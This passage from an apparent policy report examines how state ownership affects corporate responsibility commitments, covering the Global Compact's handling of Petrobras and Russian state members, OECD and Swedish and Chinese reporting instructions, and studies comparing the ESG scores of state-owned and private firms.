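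Relying on courts makes sense for an organisation that cannot investigate for itself. It works less well when the owner state also controls the courts, because those courts may never issue the finding of guilt that the Compact needs.

### Petrobras and the bribery scheme

Brazil's courts did find defendants guilty in a bribery case at Petrobras. The company was a prominent member of the Compact. In 2006 the United Nations named Petrobras's chief executive to the Compact's first board.

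For nearly a decade, Petrobras's contracts with suppliers regularly included an extra 3% that went to politicians, political parties and senior Petrobras managers, according to *Decision to exclude Petróleo Brasileiro S.A. (Petrobras)* (2016) by KLP, a Norwegian pension investor. Investigators began exposing the scheme in 2014 in an operation known as Lava Jato, or Car Wash. The World Bank's *Enhancing Government Effectiveness and Transparency* describes Petrobras as a "slush fund" that politicians and officials used to enrich themselves and finance their campaigns.

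The UN Global Compact's grades for Petrobras's reports showed no sign of any of this. It placed every report the company filed between July 2011 and July 2022 at its "Advanced" level, including three from before the scandal broke. A note on the company's profile says that members, not the Compact, are responsible for the contents of their reports. Petrobras also tells the public, on an undated page titled *Support for Principles and Initiatives*, that it carries out its activities "in accordance with the ten principles", and it lists the fight against corruption among them.

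The Compact appears to have taken no public action against Petrobras, although its staff may have raised the scandal privately. Petrobras stayed a member, and its chief executive reaffirmed the commitment in the company's *Message from the CEO* for 2025.

Prosecutors and courts did far more. The World Bank reports that Lava Jato had led to more than 200 convictions by October 2018, including those of top executives and politicians. Aldemir Bendine, a former Petrobras chief executive, was among them, convicted in March 2018. The Council on Ethics (2019), which advises Norway's sovereign wealth fund on its investments, cited his conviction in its review of the company. Brazil's Supreme Court annulled that verdict on procedural grounds in 2019 and later threw out others, so the number of convictions overstates how many people the courts finally held responsible.

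Petrobras appeared in many of these cases as a victim. It joined prosecutors as a co-plaintiff in 18 lawsuits and assisted the prosecution in 71 criminal proceedings, according to TB Petroleum's *Petrobras returns to the anti-corruption initiative of the World Economic Forum*, and the authorities returned more than 4.5 billion reais to it. But in a 2018 settlement with the US Department of Justice, Petrobras accepted responsibility for its former managers' conduct and agreed to pay $853 million, most of it to Brazil. Under the Compact's current rules, such an admission would allow staff to open a case themselves.

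Investors also acted. KLP sold its holdings in Petrobras in June 2016, even though the company had already replaced senior managers and written a much more thorough anti-corruption programme.

Both descriptions of Petrobras are partly right. The overpayments cost the company money, and its own managers helped arrange them. But many of the people who gained were politicians, who had not signed the Compact and could not be disciplined under it. They could be prosecuted because criminal law applies to everyone and Brazil's prosecutors and judges were independent enough to pursue people close to the government. In a country with weaker courts, state ownership might have shielded the scheme permanently.

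Private companies were also deeply involved. The World Bank notes that Brazil's main construction groups were at the centre of the contracts in question. So the case does not show that state-owned companies are more corrupt than private ones. It does suggest a particular risk of state ownership, namely that politicians can treat a company's budget as their own while its managers keep filing reports about integrity.

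### Russian members after the invasion of Ukraine

Russia's state-owned members belonged to the government accused of atrocities, whereas in Sudan the accused government was a business partner. *Sanctioned Russian Firms Allowed to Flaunt Human Rights, Anti-Corruption Credentials by UN* (Dimitriadis, Byline Times) reported that the Compact still listed 85 Russian participants in March 2022, a month after Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. They included the state-controlled bank Sberbank, the national railway and the diamond miner Alrosa, all of which were under Western sanctions. The oil company Rosneft was still calling itself a "LEAD" participant, a title the Compact had given in 2021 to members it considered especially engaged.

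The Compact's chief executive, Sanda Ojiambo, echoed the UN Secretary-General in deploring Russia's aggression "in the strongest terms", and the Compact published a guide to help businesses respond to the humanitarian crisis. But it did not answer Dimitriadis's questions about its Russian members. He calculated that the members affected by sanctions, either directly or through their shareholders, would normally pay the Compact a total of about $455,000 a year.

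Several state-controlled members have kept reporting since then:

- **Russian Railways**, which is wholly state-owned, sent a "grace letter" in November 2022, a request for more time, and filed its next report in February 2024. The delay says little about the war, since Petrobras filed its own 2023 report on the same day. The UN Global Compact still listed the railway as active in August 2026, with its next report due in July 2027, which implies that it had filed that year.
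- **Alrosa**, in which Russia's federal and regional governments together hold most of the shares, filed in August 2022, December 2023 and July 2024. The UN Global Compact listed it as active in September 2026, also with a report due in July 2027.
- **Rosneft** says in Rosneft's *ESG ratings* that it filed a report in 2023. In August 2026 its website was still advertising the ten principles and the 2021 award, on a page called *The UN Global Compact*.

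Zarubezhneft has also stayed active. The exception is Gazprom Neft, which stopped reporting after 2021, but there is no sign that it did so in protest or that the Compact removed it because of the war. Lukoil, a private company, was still active in January 2026, so a Russian company did not need a government owner to stay on the list.

The Compact's rules help explain why so little changed. The Compact bars companies under UN sanctions, but the sanctions on these companies came from Britain, the United States and the European Union. Russia and China can both veto UN sanctions. A Russian court is very unlikely to find a state company guilty of helping the war. If the Compact wanted a local network's help with a complaint, it would have to turn to one with close ties to the Russian state. The UN Global Compact Network Russia lists Vnesheconombank, a Russian state corporation, as its chair from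 2013, and Rosneft and Russian Railways among its members.

There is still a reasonable case for not removing some of these companies from the Compact. Alrosa did not decide to invade Ukraine, and its managers could not have stopped the invasion. Its main connection to the war is the taxes and dividends it pays to the government, and the Compact's board had decided in the PetroChina case that operating under a repressive government was not enough on its own to justify removal. A railway that carries an army's tanks to the front is different because the transport is the company's own work. The Compact's principles apply to that work no matter who ordered it, so a government order does not excuse the breach.

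### What the owner state owes

Moody-Stuart left the Chinese government's conduct to other governments, treating the owner's role as a reason for the Compact to step back. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights' *Report of the Working Group on the issue of human rights* (2016) instead treats that role as a reason to expect more of the owner. The group, a panel of experts that reports to the UN Human Rights Council, starts from the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Council endorsed unanimously in 2011. Under the fourth principle, states should take "additional steps" to prevent abuses by companies they own or control, beyond those they take for private companies.

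The Working Group gives practical reasons for this. A government that owns a company can watch it more closely than a regulator can, and the company's managers usually report to a state body. People tend to judge the state and the company by each other's records. A government will also find it harder to persuade private companies to respect human rights if its own companies do not.

None of this excuses the company. Under the Guiding Principles, all businesses have a responsibility to respect human rights, whoever owns them and whether or not they have signed anything. On that view, CNPC had responsibilities in Sudan even though it had never joined the Compact. The Guiding Principles did not exist in 2009, but at least on paper they now cover the company that operated in Sudan as well as the one that signed the Compact.

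The Guiding Principles have little force of their own. They are not a treaty, and the fourth doesn't specify what additional steps states should take. Governments are free to ignore the Working Group's suggestions. Only 20 states, including Brazil and Russia but not China, answered the group's questionnaire on their role in the economy.

The report has more legal weight where it describes existing obligations. Under human rights treaties, a state must take reasonable steps to protect people from abuses by companies, and it can be responsible if it fails to prevent, investigate or remedy them. Brazil's prosecution of the Petrobras bribery scheme is the kind of investigation and punishment this duty calls for, although bribery is usually not itself a human rights abuse.

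Under international law, a company's act can also count as the state's own act, but state ownership alone is not enough. According to the Working Group, the company must depend completely on the state, use governmental powers granted by law, or act on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. If a government orders its railway to move troops, the transport could therefore count as the government's act. A state-owned diamond miner's ordinary sales probably would not. CNPC's operations in Sudan would be harder to classify, because an outsider would need to know whether officials in Beijing had directed them or had only approved of the profits.

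That evidence is hard to get, and even a clear case may not lead to a remedy. UN treaty bodies can criticise a government but cannot force it to pay compensation or change its policy. The Compact has no procedure for complaints against an owner state. People harmed by a state-owned company may find that the company blames its owner and that no court will hear a case against the owner.

A government could try to reduce its legal exposure by keeping its distance from a company it owns and never giving it written instructions. That would make it harder to attribute the company's acts to the state, but the state would still have a duty to protect people from them. The Working Group instead wants governments to tell their companies publicly what they expect. In 2016, only a minority of states had done so for human rights.

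## What happens when the owner state makes a voluntary code an instruction?

A government can instruct all the companies it owns to follow a code, rather than wait for each one to sign it. The OECD has advised governments on how to act as owners since 2005, and it added a chapter on sustainability to its advice in 2024. By then, Sweden and China had been instructing their state-owned companies to report on sustainability for more than 15 years.

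### What the OECD asks of governments

The OECD's *Guidelines on Corporate Governance of State-Owned Enterprises* (2024) address governments rather than companies. The guidelines are not binding. Adhering countries agree to take "due account" of them, and each government decides how to achieve the recommended results. An OECD working party monitors what countries do, partly through country reviews.

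Estmark Power, the hypothetical company, belongs to a government that also writes the rules for every other electricity company. The Guidelines recommend that different officials do these two jobs and, ideally, that a single office manage all the state's shareholdings. Sweden works roughly this way. Under the Swedish Government's *State Ownership Policy 2025* (2025), the officials who manage the state's shares typically don't work in the units that regulate the same companies. This makes it harder for a minister to write rules that favour a state company, or to use the company as a tool of energy policy, but the conflict of interest remains because both groups of officials answer to the same cabinet.

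The Guidelines also tell governments to set clear expectations and then stay out of management. A government should redefine those expectations openly, and only when a company's mission has fundamentally changed. The commentary is more lenient and accepts that changing circumstances may sometimes justify new objectives, as long as the government makes such changes openly and not too often.

Under these rules, Estmark's energy ministry could not simply phone the company and tell it to reopen two coal plants. If the country needed the plants to maintain its electricity supply, the government could impose a public service obligation, which it should identify publicly and pay for separately. Estmark might still reopen the plants and miss its 2030 target, but the public would know who had made the decision and what it cost.

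The sustainability chapter divides responsibilities between the state and the board in the same way. Where a state has sustainability goals, it should set "concrete and ambitious" expectations for its companies, discuss them regularly with their boards, and report publicly on whether the companies meet them. Each board then sets its company's targets, looks for harm the business may do to people and the environment, and considers sustainability when it evaluates the managers. Estmark's government might say it expects emissions to fall in line with national climate goals, and the board might respond with the target of cutting them by a third by 2030. The board could also aim higher, since the Guidelines say the state's expectations are not a ceiling.

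Companies should disclose their policies, risks, targets and performance, using recognised international standards. If they announce a long-term goal, they may publish interim targets and explain what they will do if they fall behind. Governments should consider phasing in independent checks of these reports.

In October 2023, while the OECD was still revising its Guidelines, TUAC, which represents trade unions at the OECD, complained in *OECD review of state-owned enterprises needs to aim higher* (2023) that the revision gave shareholders' interests more weight than social and environmental goals. TUAC wanted state-owned companies to be models on pay, safety and climate, whatever private companies were doing. It also wanted the Guidelines to state explicitly that these companies should apply the OECD's standards for multinationals throughout their supply chains. The final commentary says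 that those standards apply to state-owned companies and asks them to look for risks along the supply chain. But it still tells governments to respect the rights of all shareholders when they set expectations, which could limit how much a partly private company like Equinor spends on the state's social goals.

PRI, a network of investors that promotes responsible investment, had a different complaint. It argued that active ownership should be part of the job of the officials who hold the shares, not "a pure voluntary option". The final commentary says that these officials may decide "on a voluntary basis" to add sustainability goals to what they expect of companies. The advice on turning voluntary codes into instructions is itself voluntary, and officials can follow it without adding sustainability goals.

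### How far governments and companies follow

The OECD's *Sustainability and state ownership* (2024) surveyed 31 jurisdictions. All of them applied general climate laws to state-owned and private companies alike, but only eight (26%) had put climate goals into their ownership policy. Nine had climate-related policies or expectations for particular companies. The figures come from a 2022 OECD study that predates the sustainability chapter, so they can't show whether the chapter has changed anything.

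The companies did much better on the simplest measure of reporting. In 2022, 441 of 479 listed state-owned companies (92%) disclosed some sustainability information. Only about half disclosed operational emissions, which come from their own activities and purchased energy. Fewer than a quarter disclosed value-chain emissions, which include those from suppliers and from customers using the product. Value-chain emissions usually make up most of an oil company's total.

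| What companies disclosed | State-owned, by number | State-owned, by market value | All listed companies, by market value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any sustainability information | 92% | 98% | 86% |
| Operational emissions | 51% | 72% | Nearly 80% |
| Value-chain emissions | 23% | 27% | Nearly 70% |

The figure of 86% comes from the OECD's *Sustainability reporting and disclosure*, which covers nearly 44,000 listed companies. Only about 9,600 of them, or 22%, disclosed anything, but most of the rest are small, so comparing this share with the state-owned companies' 92% exaggerates the state-owned companies' lead. Weighting companies by market value reduces the effect of size, and on that basis the state-owned companies are only modestly ahead on general disclosure and well behind on value-chain emissions.

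About 200 of the 479 companies published sustainability information without giving a figure for their operational emissions. An emissions figure lets readers check whether a company's record is improving, which a description of its policies does not.

The sample also leaves out unlisted companies, such as Pemex, which probably disclose less. The OECD's *An overview of sustainability in the SOE sector* cites an estimate that state-owned companies directly emitted 6.2 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases in 2019, more than the European Union. It adds that the true total is likely much higher because some national oil companies and steelmakers do not report their emissions.

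### What governments do now

The OECD followed the Guidelines with a report on how governments can carry out the sustainability chapter. Idrizi, Irmscher and McMeekin prepared it mainly from information that governments and some companies volunteered. Governments with nothing to show had little reason to reply, so the report is a better guide to what is possible than to what is typical. In May 2026 the OECD published a similar review of ten Asian jurisdictions, including China and India, according to Chartered Secretary's *State Ownership and Sustainability in Asia* (2026).

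The earlier report, the OECD's *The role of the state in advancing sustainability in SOEs*, is most useful on monitoring. It separates checking whether a company has adopted the required plans and policies from checking what happened to its emissions or its workers. Many of its examples check adoption. Peru's ownership agency asks companies for evidence every year and rates their practices from one (non-existent) to six (leading). Ireland's agency sends a standard questionnaire twice a year, which covers emission cuts as well as disclosure.

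Finland goes further by requiring its state-owned companies to report operational and value-chain emissions every year, and it tracks their performance across a portfolio of 71 companies. One of its indicators, emissions per million euros, can fall even when emissions do not. Suppose a refinery emits 1,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide and sells €10 million of fuel, which is 100 tonnes per million euros of sales. If fuel prices double and nothing else changes, the figure falls to 50 tonnes.

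The OECD's main example of an instruction changing a company's strategy is EDF, the French electricity company. The agency that holds the French state's shares issued a charter of social and environmental expectations, and EDF built them into its statement of purpose and its plan to become carbon neutral before 2050. The OECD presents this as a significant shift that the state achieved without interfering in how EDF runs its business. But EDF generates most of its electricity from nuclear power, so a low-carbon future already suited it commercially. A coal company closing its mines because of such a charter would be much stronger evidence that an instruction can change strategy.

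### Sweden makes reporting compulsory

The Global Reporting Initiative (GRI) is an independent body that publishes standards for what companies should disclose about their effects on the environment, workers and society. *Hållbart företagande genom certifiering* (Walter, 2010), a study of how Swedish state companies introduced the standards, notes that people mostly knew GRI as a voluntary system. In November 2007 the Swedish government made GRI reporting compulsory for the companies it owned. All 55 had to file a GRI report by 31 March each year, starting in 2009, according to FMLink's *Swedish government first to require G3 sustainability reporting* (2007). The Swedish Government's *Annual report state-owned companies 2009* says that no other country had done this before.

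The order worked on a "comply or explain" basis, so a company could depart from the rules if it publicly gave its reasons. It later grew stricter in some respects. By 2024, according to the OECD, a report had to identify the company's most important sustainability issues, set out its targets and measure its performance against them. An independent auditor had to check it. The rules then covered 73 companies of every size, whereas Swedish law required such reports from private companies only if they had more than 250 employees.

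*Sweden pioneers a global first in sustainability reporting* says that some of the original 55 companies, such as the energy company Vattenfall, already used GRI, while others had never produced such a report. The order therefore extended a duty to report from some of the companies to all of them, though a company could publish an explanation instead. The reports of companies like Vattenfall can't be credited to the order, which probably made the most difference to small companies that had been under no legal or investor pressure to report.

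Fogelberg points out in *A step in the right direction* that using an international standard had another advantage, because people could compare state companies with others in the same sector, in Sweden and abroad. She worked for GRI, which had an interest in the policy's success, but the point is sound. A government that writes its own reporting rules can choose questions its companies will find easy to answer.

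It is much harder to say whether the companies behaved better. According to the foreword to *Increasing responsibility through transparency* (Windell 2010), the government wanted to raise the companies' ambitions on sustainability and saw better reporting as a tool for doing so. But the government published the study, which Karolina Windell co-wrote, in September 2010, after only two rounds of compulsory reports. By then it was possible to see whether a company had hired a sustainability manager, but too early to tell whether a power company had changed what it burned. A convincing test would compare the companies' emissions and labour records over a decade with those of similar private companies that had no such order.

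The Swedish order also changed over time. An earlier version of the ownership policy required state companies to report in accordance with GRI, as the extract in Global NAPs' *Sweden* shows. By 2024 they could use GRI or another internationally accepted framework. The government's policy of 20 February 2025 doesn't mention GRI. It instructs companies to follow the sustainability reporting rules for listed companies, and still allows them to deviate if they justify it in their annual report.

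This is not clearly a retreat, because the EU's rules for large and listed companies are detailed and the OECD had already expected EU standards to replace GRI for many of the companies. The new policy is also stricter in one respect. The Swedish Government's *State Ownership Policy 2020* (2020) expected companies to be good examples in their industry on the environment and to work towards national climate goals. The 2025 version keeps that expectation and adds that companies with a material effect on the environment must set ambitious targets and concrete transition plans, and that this work must lead to "actual improvements". Both versions also use the Global Compact's ten principles as a guide to how state companies should behave, whether or not a company has joined the Compact.

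Still, the Swedish government's priorities had changed. When it announced the new policy in *New ownership policy for state-owned enterprises* (2025), it promised a "greater focus on profitability". Sweden also gave up some control over the reporting duty by tying it to the rules for listed companies. If the EU loosens those rules, Swedish state companies may have to disclose less without anyone in the Swedish government deciding that they should.

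### China writes its own instructions

The Chinese government owns its largest industrial companies, including State Grid, Sinopec and CNPC, through the State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC). Their conduct matters a great deal for the climate. Among the world's 100 highest-emitting listed companies, the public sector owns 64% of the shares in the Chinese ones, compared with 18% across the whole group, according to the OECD.

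In its first document of 2008, SASAC told the companies under central government control to fulfil eight social responsibilities. These included making a sustained profit, saving resources and protecting the environment, as well as safety at work, employees' rights and charity. SASAC also told companies with experience in the area to publish regular reports. In late 2009 it told all the central companies to publish a report within three years, and by its own account they had all done so by 2012.

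More recent instructions focus on the central companies' listed subsidiaries. A SASAC plan of May 2022 called for more of these subsidiaries to publish environmental, social and governance reports, and aimed for all of them to do so by 2023. SASAC then circulated a standard set of indicators for the reports.

Sweden had made an outside body's code compulsory, while SASAC wrote its own. Writing the code gives the owner more control over what counts as responsible conduct. SASAC has little reason to add a question that embarrasses the government, as an outside body like GRI can. *State-Owned Entities as Key Actors* nevertheless discusses both countries' ownership policies as examples of good practice. That may be a fair judgement of the policies, but it doesn't show what the companies did with them.

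Christopher Marquis and Cuili Qian addressed that question in *Corporate Social Responsibility Reporting in China* (2014), which covers reporting by about 1,600 listed Chinese companies, both state-owned and private, from 2006 to 2009. SASAC issued its guidelines during that period, in 2008. Marquis and Qian treated the government's statements as signals of what it wanted, and examined which companies responded by publishing a report and whether real activity lay behind it. They called a report with little activity behind it symbolic.

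Marquis and Qian argue that companies that depend on the government have reason to publish a report because it shows that they are listening, but whether they also act depends on the risk that officials will check. They found that companies were more likely to back their reports with substantive action where the government was more likely to monitor them, such as in regions with better-developed government institutions. An owner that counts reports may therefore see rapid progress while many companies change very little.

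This fits the record of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, where results seemed to depend on outside checks. It also suggests that private companies can respond to a government's wishes without an order. However, the study covers only the first years of Chinese reporting. Stock exchanges also began requiring reports from some listed companies at the end of 2008, so SASAC was not the only source of pressure.

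*Government's green grip* (Wijen, Heugens and Wang, 2021) compares the environmental performance of Chinese companies under different levels of government. Companies under the most central and the most local control both performed significantly worse than those in between. If checking matters, the companies closest to the central government might have been expected to behave best, because the most powerful owner is watching them.

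Wijen and colleagues explain this by two opposing influences. Pressure from several authorities improves a company's performance, while the autonomy of local governments worsens it. A company owned by a small town may face demands from the town, the province and the central government, but the town can protect it because it provides jobs and taxes. A centrally owned company lacks this local protection, but it may also have fewer authorities above it making demands.

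A made-up example shows how the two influences can produce this pattern. Suppose pressure from above adds 1 point to a central company's score, 3 to a provincial company's and 4 to a town company's, while local protection subtracts 0, 1 and 3. The totals are 1, 2 and 1, so the provincial company does best. The study found that the strength of the government's influence also depended on how strict the environmental rules were in a company's industry and how well the authorities could monitor pollution.

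SASAC directly instructs the centrally controlled companies. The study is evidence against the idea that a more powerful owner necessarily gets better conduct, but it doesn't show that SASAC's instructions failed, since central companies might have performed even worse without them. Rank may partly explain their poor performance. The heads of the largest central companies are senior officials, and a local environmental inspector may hesitate to fine a company whose head outranks everyone in the inspector's office.

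### Who can take an instruction back?

The Swedish state bound 55 companies with one decision, including small companies, which are the most likely to leave the Global Compact. Persuading 55 private companies to sign and keep a code would take years. But an owner with this power can also release all its companies at once.

Suppose 55 private companies have each signed a code, and each has a 10% chance of dropping it in any year. If they decide independently, five or six will probably leave in the first year, and almost certainly not all of them. Now suppose a single government owns all 55 and has a 10% chance each year of withdrawing its instruction to follow the code. In most years no company leaves, but about once a decade all 55 become free to stop. The average loss in the first year is the same, but losing every company at once is much more likely. The difference is smaller in reality,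 because private companies watch one another and often abandon promises together, and some state companies would keep reporting out of habit or to satisfy their lenders.

How easily a government can withdraw an instruction depends on its form. The OECD's examples range from letters that last a year to acts of parliament.

| Form of instruction | Example | What it takes to change it |
|---|---|---|
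| Annual letter of expectations | Costa Rica | Next year's letter |
| Objectives for individual companies | Switzerland, set for four years | A decision of the Federal Council, the Swiss government |
| Ownership policy | Sweden | A government decision |
| Law | Spain's 2011 act requiring state companies to publish sustainability reports | A new law |

Sweden's 2025 policy took effect at that year's annual general meetings, which most companies had to hold by the end of April, about ten weeks after the government adopted the policy. Parliament did not have to approve it. The government must still report to parliament every year on how it manages the companies, and members of the public can question the boards of majority-owned companies at their annual meetings. These safeguards make a change visible, and perhaps embarrassing, but they can't stop it.

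A law like Spain's is harder to repeal, but also harder to pass. A government willing to legislate can impose the same reporting duty on private companies, as the EU has done for large ones, so it doesn't need to own a company to make it report.

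## Do state-owned firms behave better or worse than private ones?

State-owned companies may behave no better than private ones, even when their government tells them to act responsibly. Among large listed companies, the state-owned ones score a little higher on the environment than similar private companies, and about the same on governance. Studies of actual emissions have found conflicting results. Most of the evidence leaves out state-owned companies that have never sold shares to the public.

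### Comparing 3,902 listed companies

Hsu, Liang and Matos (2021), in *Leviathan Inc. and Corporate Environmental Engagement*, compared 3,902 listed companies in 44 countries between 2004 and 2017. They counted a company as state-owned if a government held at least 25% of the votes at every level of the ownership chain, or at least 25% of the freely traded shares. Commercial databases miss many such companies, and checking annual reports by hand raised the number of state-owned observations by about a third. State-owned companies still make up only 7.8% of the 33,122 yearly observations.

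The environmental scores come from ASSET4, a Thomson Reuters database that rates companies from 0 to 100 against others in the same industry worldwide. Each score gives equal weight to cutting emissions and waste, using fewer resources, and developing greener products. ASSET4's analysts work from company reports and websites, campaign groups' websites, and the press.

State-owned companies averaged 59.3 and other companies 53.0, with the state-owned companies ahead in 35 of the 44 countries. In Norway they averaged 86.8 against 54.1 for the rest, but in Turkey they averaged 45.6 against 64.0. The gap also varied by industry. State-owned telecoms companies were eight points ahead of private ones, while state-owned utilities were slightly behind.

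Because state-owned companies cluster in certain countries and industries, Hsu and colleagues used a regression to estimate the gap after allowing for such differences. Suppose Estmark Power, the hypothetical electricity company, scored 60 in 2015. The regression in effect compares it with other electricity companies in that year, and allows for how well companies in its country usually score. In simplified form:

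environmental score = β × state-owned + country effect + industry-year effect + controls + error

"State-owned" equals 1 if a government controlled the company the year before and 0 otherwise, so β is the gap in points between state-owned companies and others. The country and industry-year effects work like the company and year effects in Berliner and Prakash's model, but they apply to whole countries and to each industry in each year. The controls include the company's size, debt and profitability, the share of it that institutional investors hold, and the country's income per person.

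With only the country and industry-year effects, the gap is 7.6 points. Adding the controls reduces it to 3.3 points (standard error 1.3), so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7 to 5.9 points. Company size probably explains much of the drop. In the same regression, a company with twice the market value of another scores about nine points higher, nearly three times the gap associated with state ownership.

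The table shows how the gap between state-owned and private companies changes for each of ASSET4's three ratings. A positive number means the state-owned companies scored higher.

| Rating | Simple averages (state-owned, private) | Gap with country and industry-year effects | Gap with all controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | 59.3, 53.0 | 7.6 | 3.3 |
| Social issues | 63.3, 53.9 | 8.9 | 4.7 |
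| Governance | 43.5, 54.7 | 1.7 (not significant) | 0.3 (not significant) |

State-owned companies' advantage varied across the parts of the environmental score. With all the controls, they scored 3.9 points higher than private companies on using fewer resources, but their 2.1-point lead on cutting emissions was not statistically significant. Hsu and colleagues also found that state-owned companies emitted about 21% less carbon dioxide per dollar of assets than similar private ones, though the plausible range runs from almost nothing to 37%. Emissions figures were available for fewer than half of the observations. Dividing by assets may also make state-owned companies look cleaner than they are if they own more land, track or buildings for the same amount of business.

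State-owned companies also score higher with two other rating agencies, by 0.64 points out of 10 with one and 1.8 out of 100 with the other. The environmental advantage is therefore probably not an artifact of ASSET4's scoring, but it is small.

### Why the governance score matters

The governance rating covers a company's board, executive pay and treatment of shareholders. State-owned companies scored 11 points lower on average, but the gap disappears after adjusting for country and industry.

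A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose every company in country A scores 75 and every company in country B scores 25. The state owns two of the 100 companies in A and 50 of the 100 in B. State-owned companies then average about 27 and private ones about 58, even though ownership makes no difference within either country. The real data partly follow this pattern. American companies averaged 75.7 for governance and almost none were state-owned, while Chinese companies averaged 23.8 and most were.

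Governance matters most for promises to follow a procedure. A company can cut its emissions by buying a better filter, even if its board is ineffective. But if it has promised to test a product, show the board the results and delay the launch if they are bad, somebody has to be able to stop the chief executive from launching anyway. Much of an AI safety framework consists of promises like this. State-owned companies' higher environmental scores are therefore weak evidence that they will keep procedural promises better than private companies do.

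The 11-point gap is also a poor reason to expect them to do worse. A private company that came under state ownership would still be in the same country, under the same company law and stock exchange rules. However, the rating mostly covers formal arrangements, and a company can have independent directors and a well-designed pay policy while its chief executive takes informal instructions from a minister.

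### Does state ownership cause the higher scores?

To test whether governments simply owned companies that were already cleaner, Hsu and colleagues used companies' ownership in 2004 to predict their scores after 2009, and found a similar gap of 3.7 points. This makes it less likely that governments had recently bought green companies and sold dirty ones. When the researchers compared each company with itself over time, its score rose by about 0.07 points for each additional percentage point of its shares that the government held, or 1.8 points for an increase of 25 percentage points.

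They then looked for events that made people worry more about the environment without changing who owned the companies. In March 2011, a tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan. Over the next three years, state-owned companies around the world raised their scores by 3.4 points more than private ones. The extra rise was larger among utilities. In countries with more than ten reactors, state-owned utilities gained about ten points more than state-owned companies in other industries, after accounting for changes at private companies.

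This fits the idea that governments used their companies to respond to public concern. But governments also tightened nuclear rules after Fukushima, and those rules may have most affected utilities that happened to be state-owned. Among the 53 nuclear companies in the sample, the researchers found no significant difference between state-owned and private ones. This group is small, but it contains the companies that the accident affected most directly.

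Unusually hot years provide only weak evidence that state-owned companies behave better. The paper reports that those in high-polluting industries responded more strongly to abnormal heat, with a coefficient of 4.6 that is significant only at the 10% level. This coefficient compares them with state-owned companies in cleaner industries, after measuring each group against private companies. The same table gives a coefficient of −8.1 for the response of state-owned companies in general. Together, the coefficients imply that state-owned companies in dirty industries gained at most about one point on private competitors, while those in cleaner industries lost ground. The exact result depends on how the researchers coded dirty industries, which the paper describes inconsistently.

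#### When the government changes

If state-owned companies do what their owners want, their environmental scores should change when a new government wants something different. Hsu and colleagues tested this using a World Bank database that classes governing parties as left, centre or right on economic policy. In the year after a government moved to the left, state-owned companies' scores rose by about 4.1 points relative to those of private companies (standard error 2.4), a result that is significant only at the 10% level.

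After a government moved to the right, state-owned companies' scores fell by 1.1 points relative to private ones, with a standard error of 1.9. The researchers suggest that even right-wing governments rarely make deep cuts to environmental work because public concern has grown, and that companies can't easily dismantle installed clean technology. The second explanation is reasonable for a wind farm, but a company can easily drop a target or a review procedure. The estimate is also too imprecise to rule out a fall of nearly five points, so it is not good evidence that commitments survive a change of government.

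Politics also appears to affect these companies' finances. Esade's *The impact of political ideology on state-owned enterprises performance* reports that state ownership hurt financial performance less under right-leaning governments. A government that wants higher profits could raise them partly by cutting environmental spending, though neither study tests this directly.

#### When the state buys in

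The study also includes a rough test of nationalisation. When the government's shareholding in companies rose by at least 25 percentage points in a year, their environmental scores rose by 1.54 points more the following year than those of private companies. The paper marks this result as significant at the 5% level, but with a standard error of 0.80 it falls just short of that threshold. Companies that were already state-owned showed no clear change.

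A gain of 1.5 points on a 100-point scale is small, and state ownership may not have caused it. Governments may choose companies that are already improving, and Hsu and colleagues suggest that some governments buy companies that have found good environmental solutions. The result is evidence against the idea that companies usually become much dirtier as soon as the state buys in. But it can't show whether they kept their earlier promises, because a company could abandon a costly target, publish several new policies and still end the year with a higher score.

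### Where the advantage is strongest

State ownership made the most difference in companies that did business mainly at home. For a company with no foreign sales, the estimated advantage of state ownership was 6.3 points. It shrank to about 1.7 points for a company that made half its sales abroad, and disappeared when foreign sales reached around two thirds of the total.

Hsu and colleagues attribute this to governments' priorities. Pollution at home affects voters, so a government gains more from a cleaner factory in its own country than from one overseas. But private companies with more foreign sales scored higher, while state-owned companies' scores hardly changed with foreign sales, so the gap closes mostly because private companies catch up. This fits poorly with the argument of Dau and colleagues that foreign scrutiny is a strong motive for state-owned companies. Foreign scrutiny may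 persuade them to join the Global Compact without improving their environmental scores.

The study found no clear effect for sovereign wealth funds, which invest a country's savings. The researchers argue that these funds mainly seek financial returns and often invest in companies whose pollution falls on other countries. That is plausible, but the test can't rule out an effect. The estimate for these funds was 3.7 points, slightly more than the 3.2 points for state ownership in the same regression, but its standard error was 3.2 and only about 1% of the observations involved such a fund. Some funds also control companies outright, as Singapore's Temasek controls Singapore Airlines, and the study counted those companies as state-owned.

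Patience alone doesn't seem to explain the advantage. Employees and long-term investment firms are patient owners too, yet companies in which they held large stakes tended to score lower. Governments may care more about the environment than these owners do, or have more money to spend on it. In a summary of an earlier version of the research, Hsu and colleagues report that the higher scores did not come at the expense of profitability. They suggest that subsidies, government contracts and loans from state banks may help explain this.

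Some of the extra environmental work may have come from managers rather than ministers. The advantage was about five points larger when the chief executive was 60 or older, although this difference was significant only at the 10% level. The advantage also grew with the chief executive's years at the company, and it was smaller when the chief executive had political connections. If managers had only been doing what the government wanted, those with connections should have done at least as much as the rest.

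State-owned companies' environmental advantage over private ones was also smaller where governance was better. The estimated advantage was about six points when both companies had a governance score of 20, and roughly zero when both scored 70. Hsu and colleagues take this as a sign that some managers were spending company money on causes they liked. The environment may still benefit, but a commitment that depends on one manager's preferences could end when that manager retires.

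### What the ratings leave out

A company can raise its environmental score by publishing more. ASSET4's analysts rely heavily on what companies disclose, and they rate a company's "commitment" to cutting emissions as well as its results. In terms of the four tests, the score mixes reporting with conduct. The study's list of leading companies gives BP, a private company, 89.9 out of 100 for the environment in 2010, the year of its Deepwater Horizon oil spill. Petrobras has 93.8 on social issues, when money from its contracts was funding bribes, although its governance score of 34.0 was a possible sign of trouble.

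*Board-level governance and corporate social responsibility* (2023) pooled 89 studies and found that most features of a company's board were strongly associated with how much the company disclosed, but only a few with how it performed. If ownership is also associated more with disclosure than with performance, a rating that combines the two will exaggerate the difference in behaviour between state-owned and private firms.

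Investors may also treat the environmental and social scores of state-owned companies differently. *State ownership and the value of sustainability*, by Wu, Pownall and colleagues, examined Chinese shares during the COVID-19 market crash. Private companies with better scores had higher returns, but for state-owned companies the scores made no difference. Investors may have found the state-owned companies' scores less informative, or may have expected the government to support those companies regardless. Either way, a state-owned company would have gained less in the stock market from a good record.

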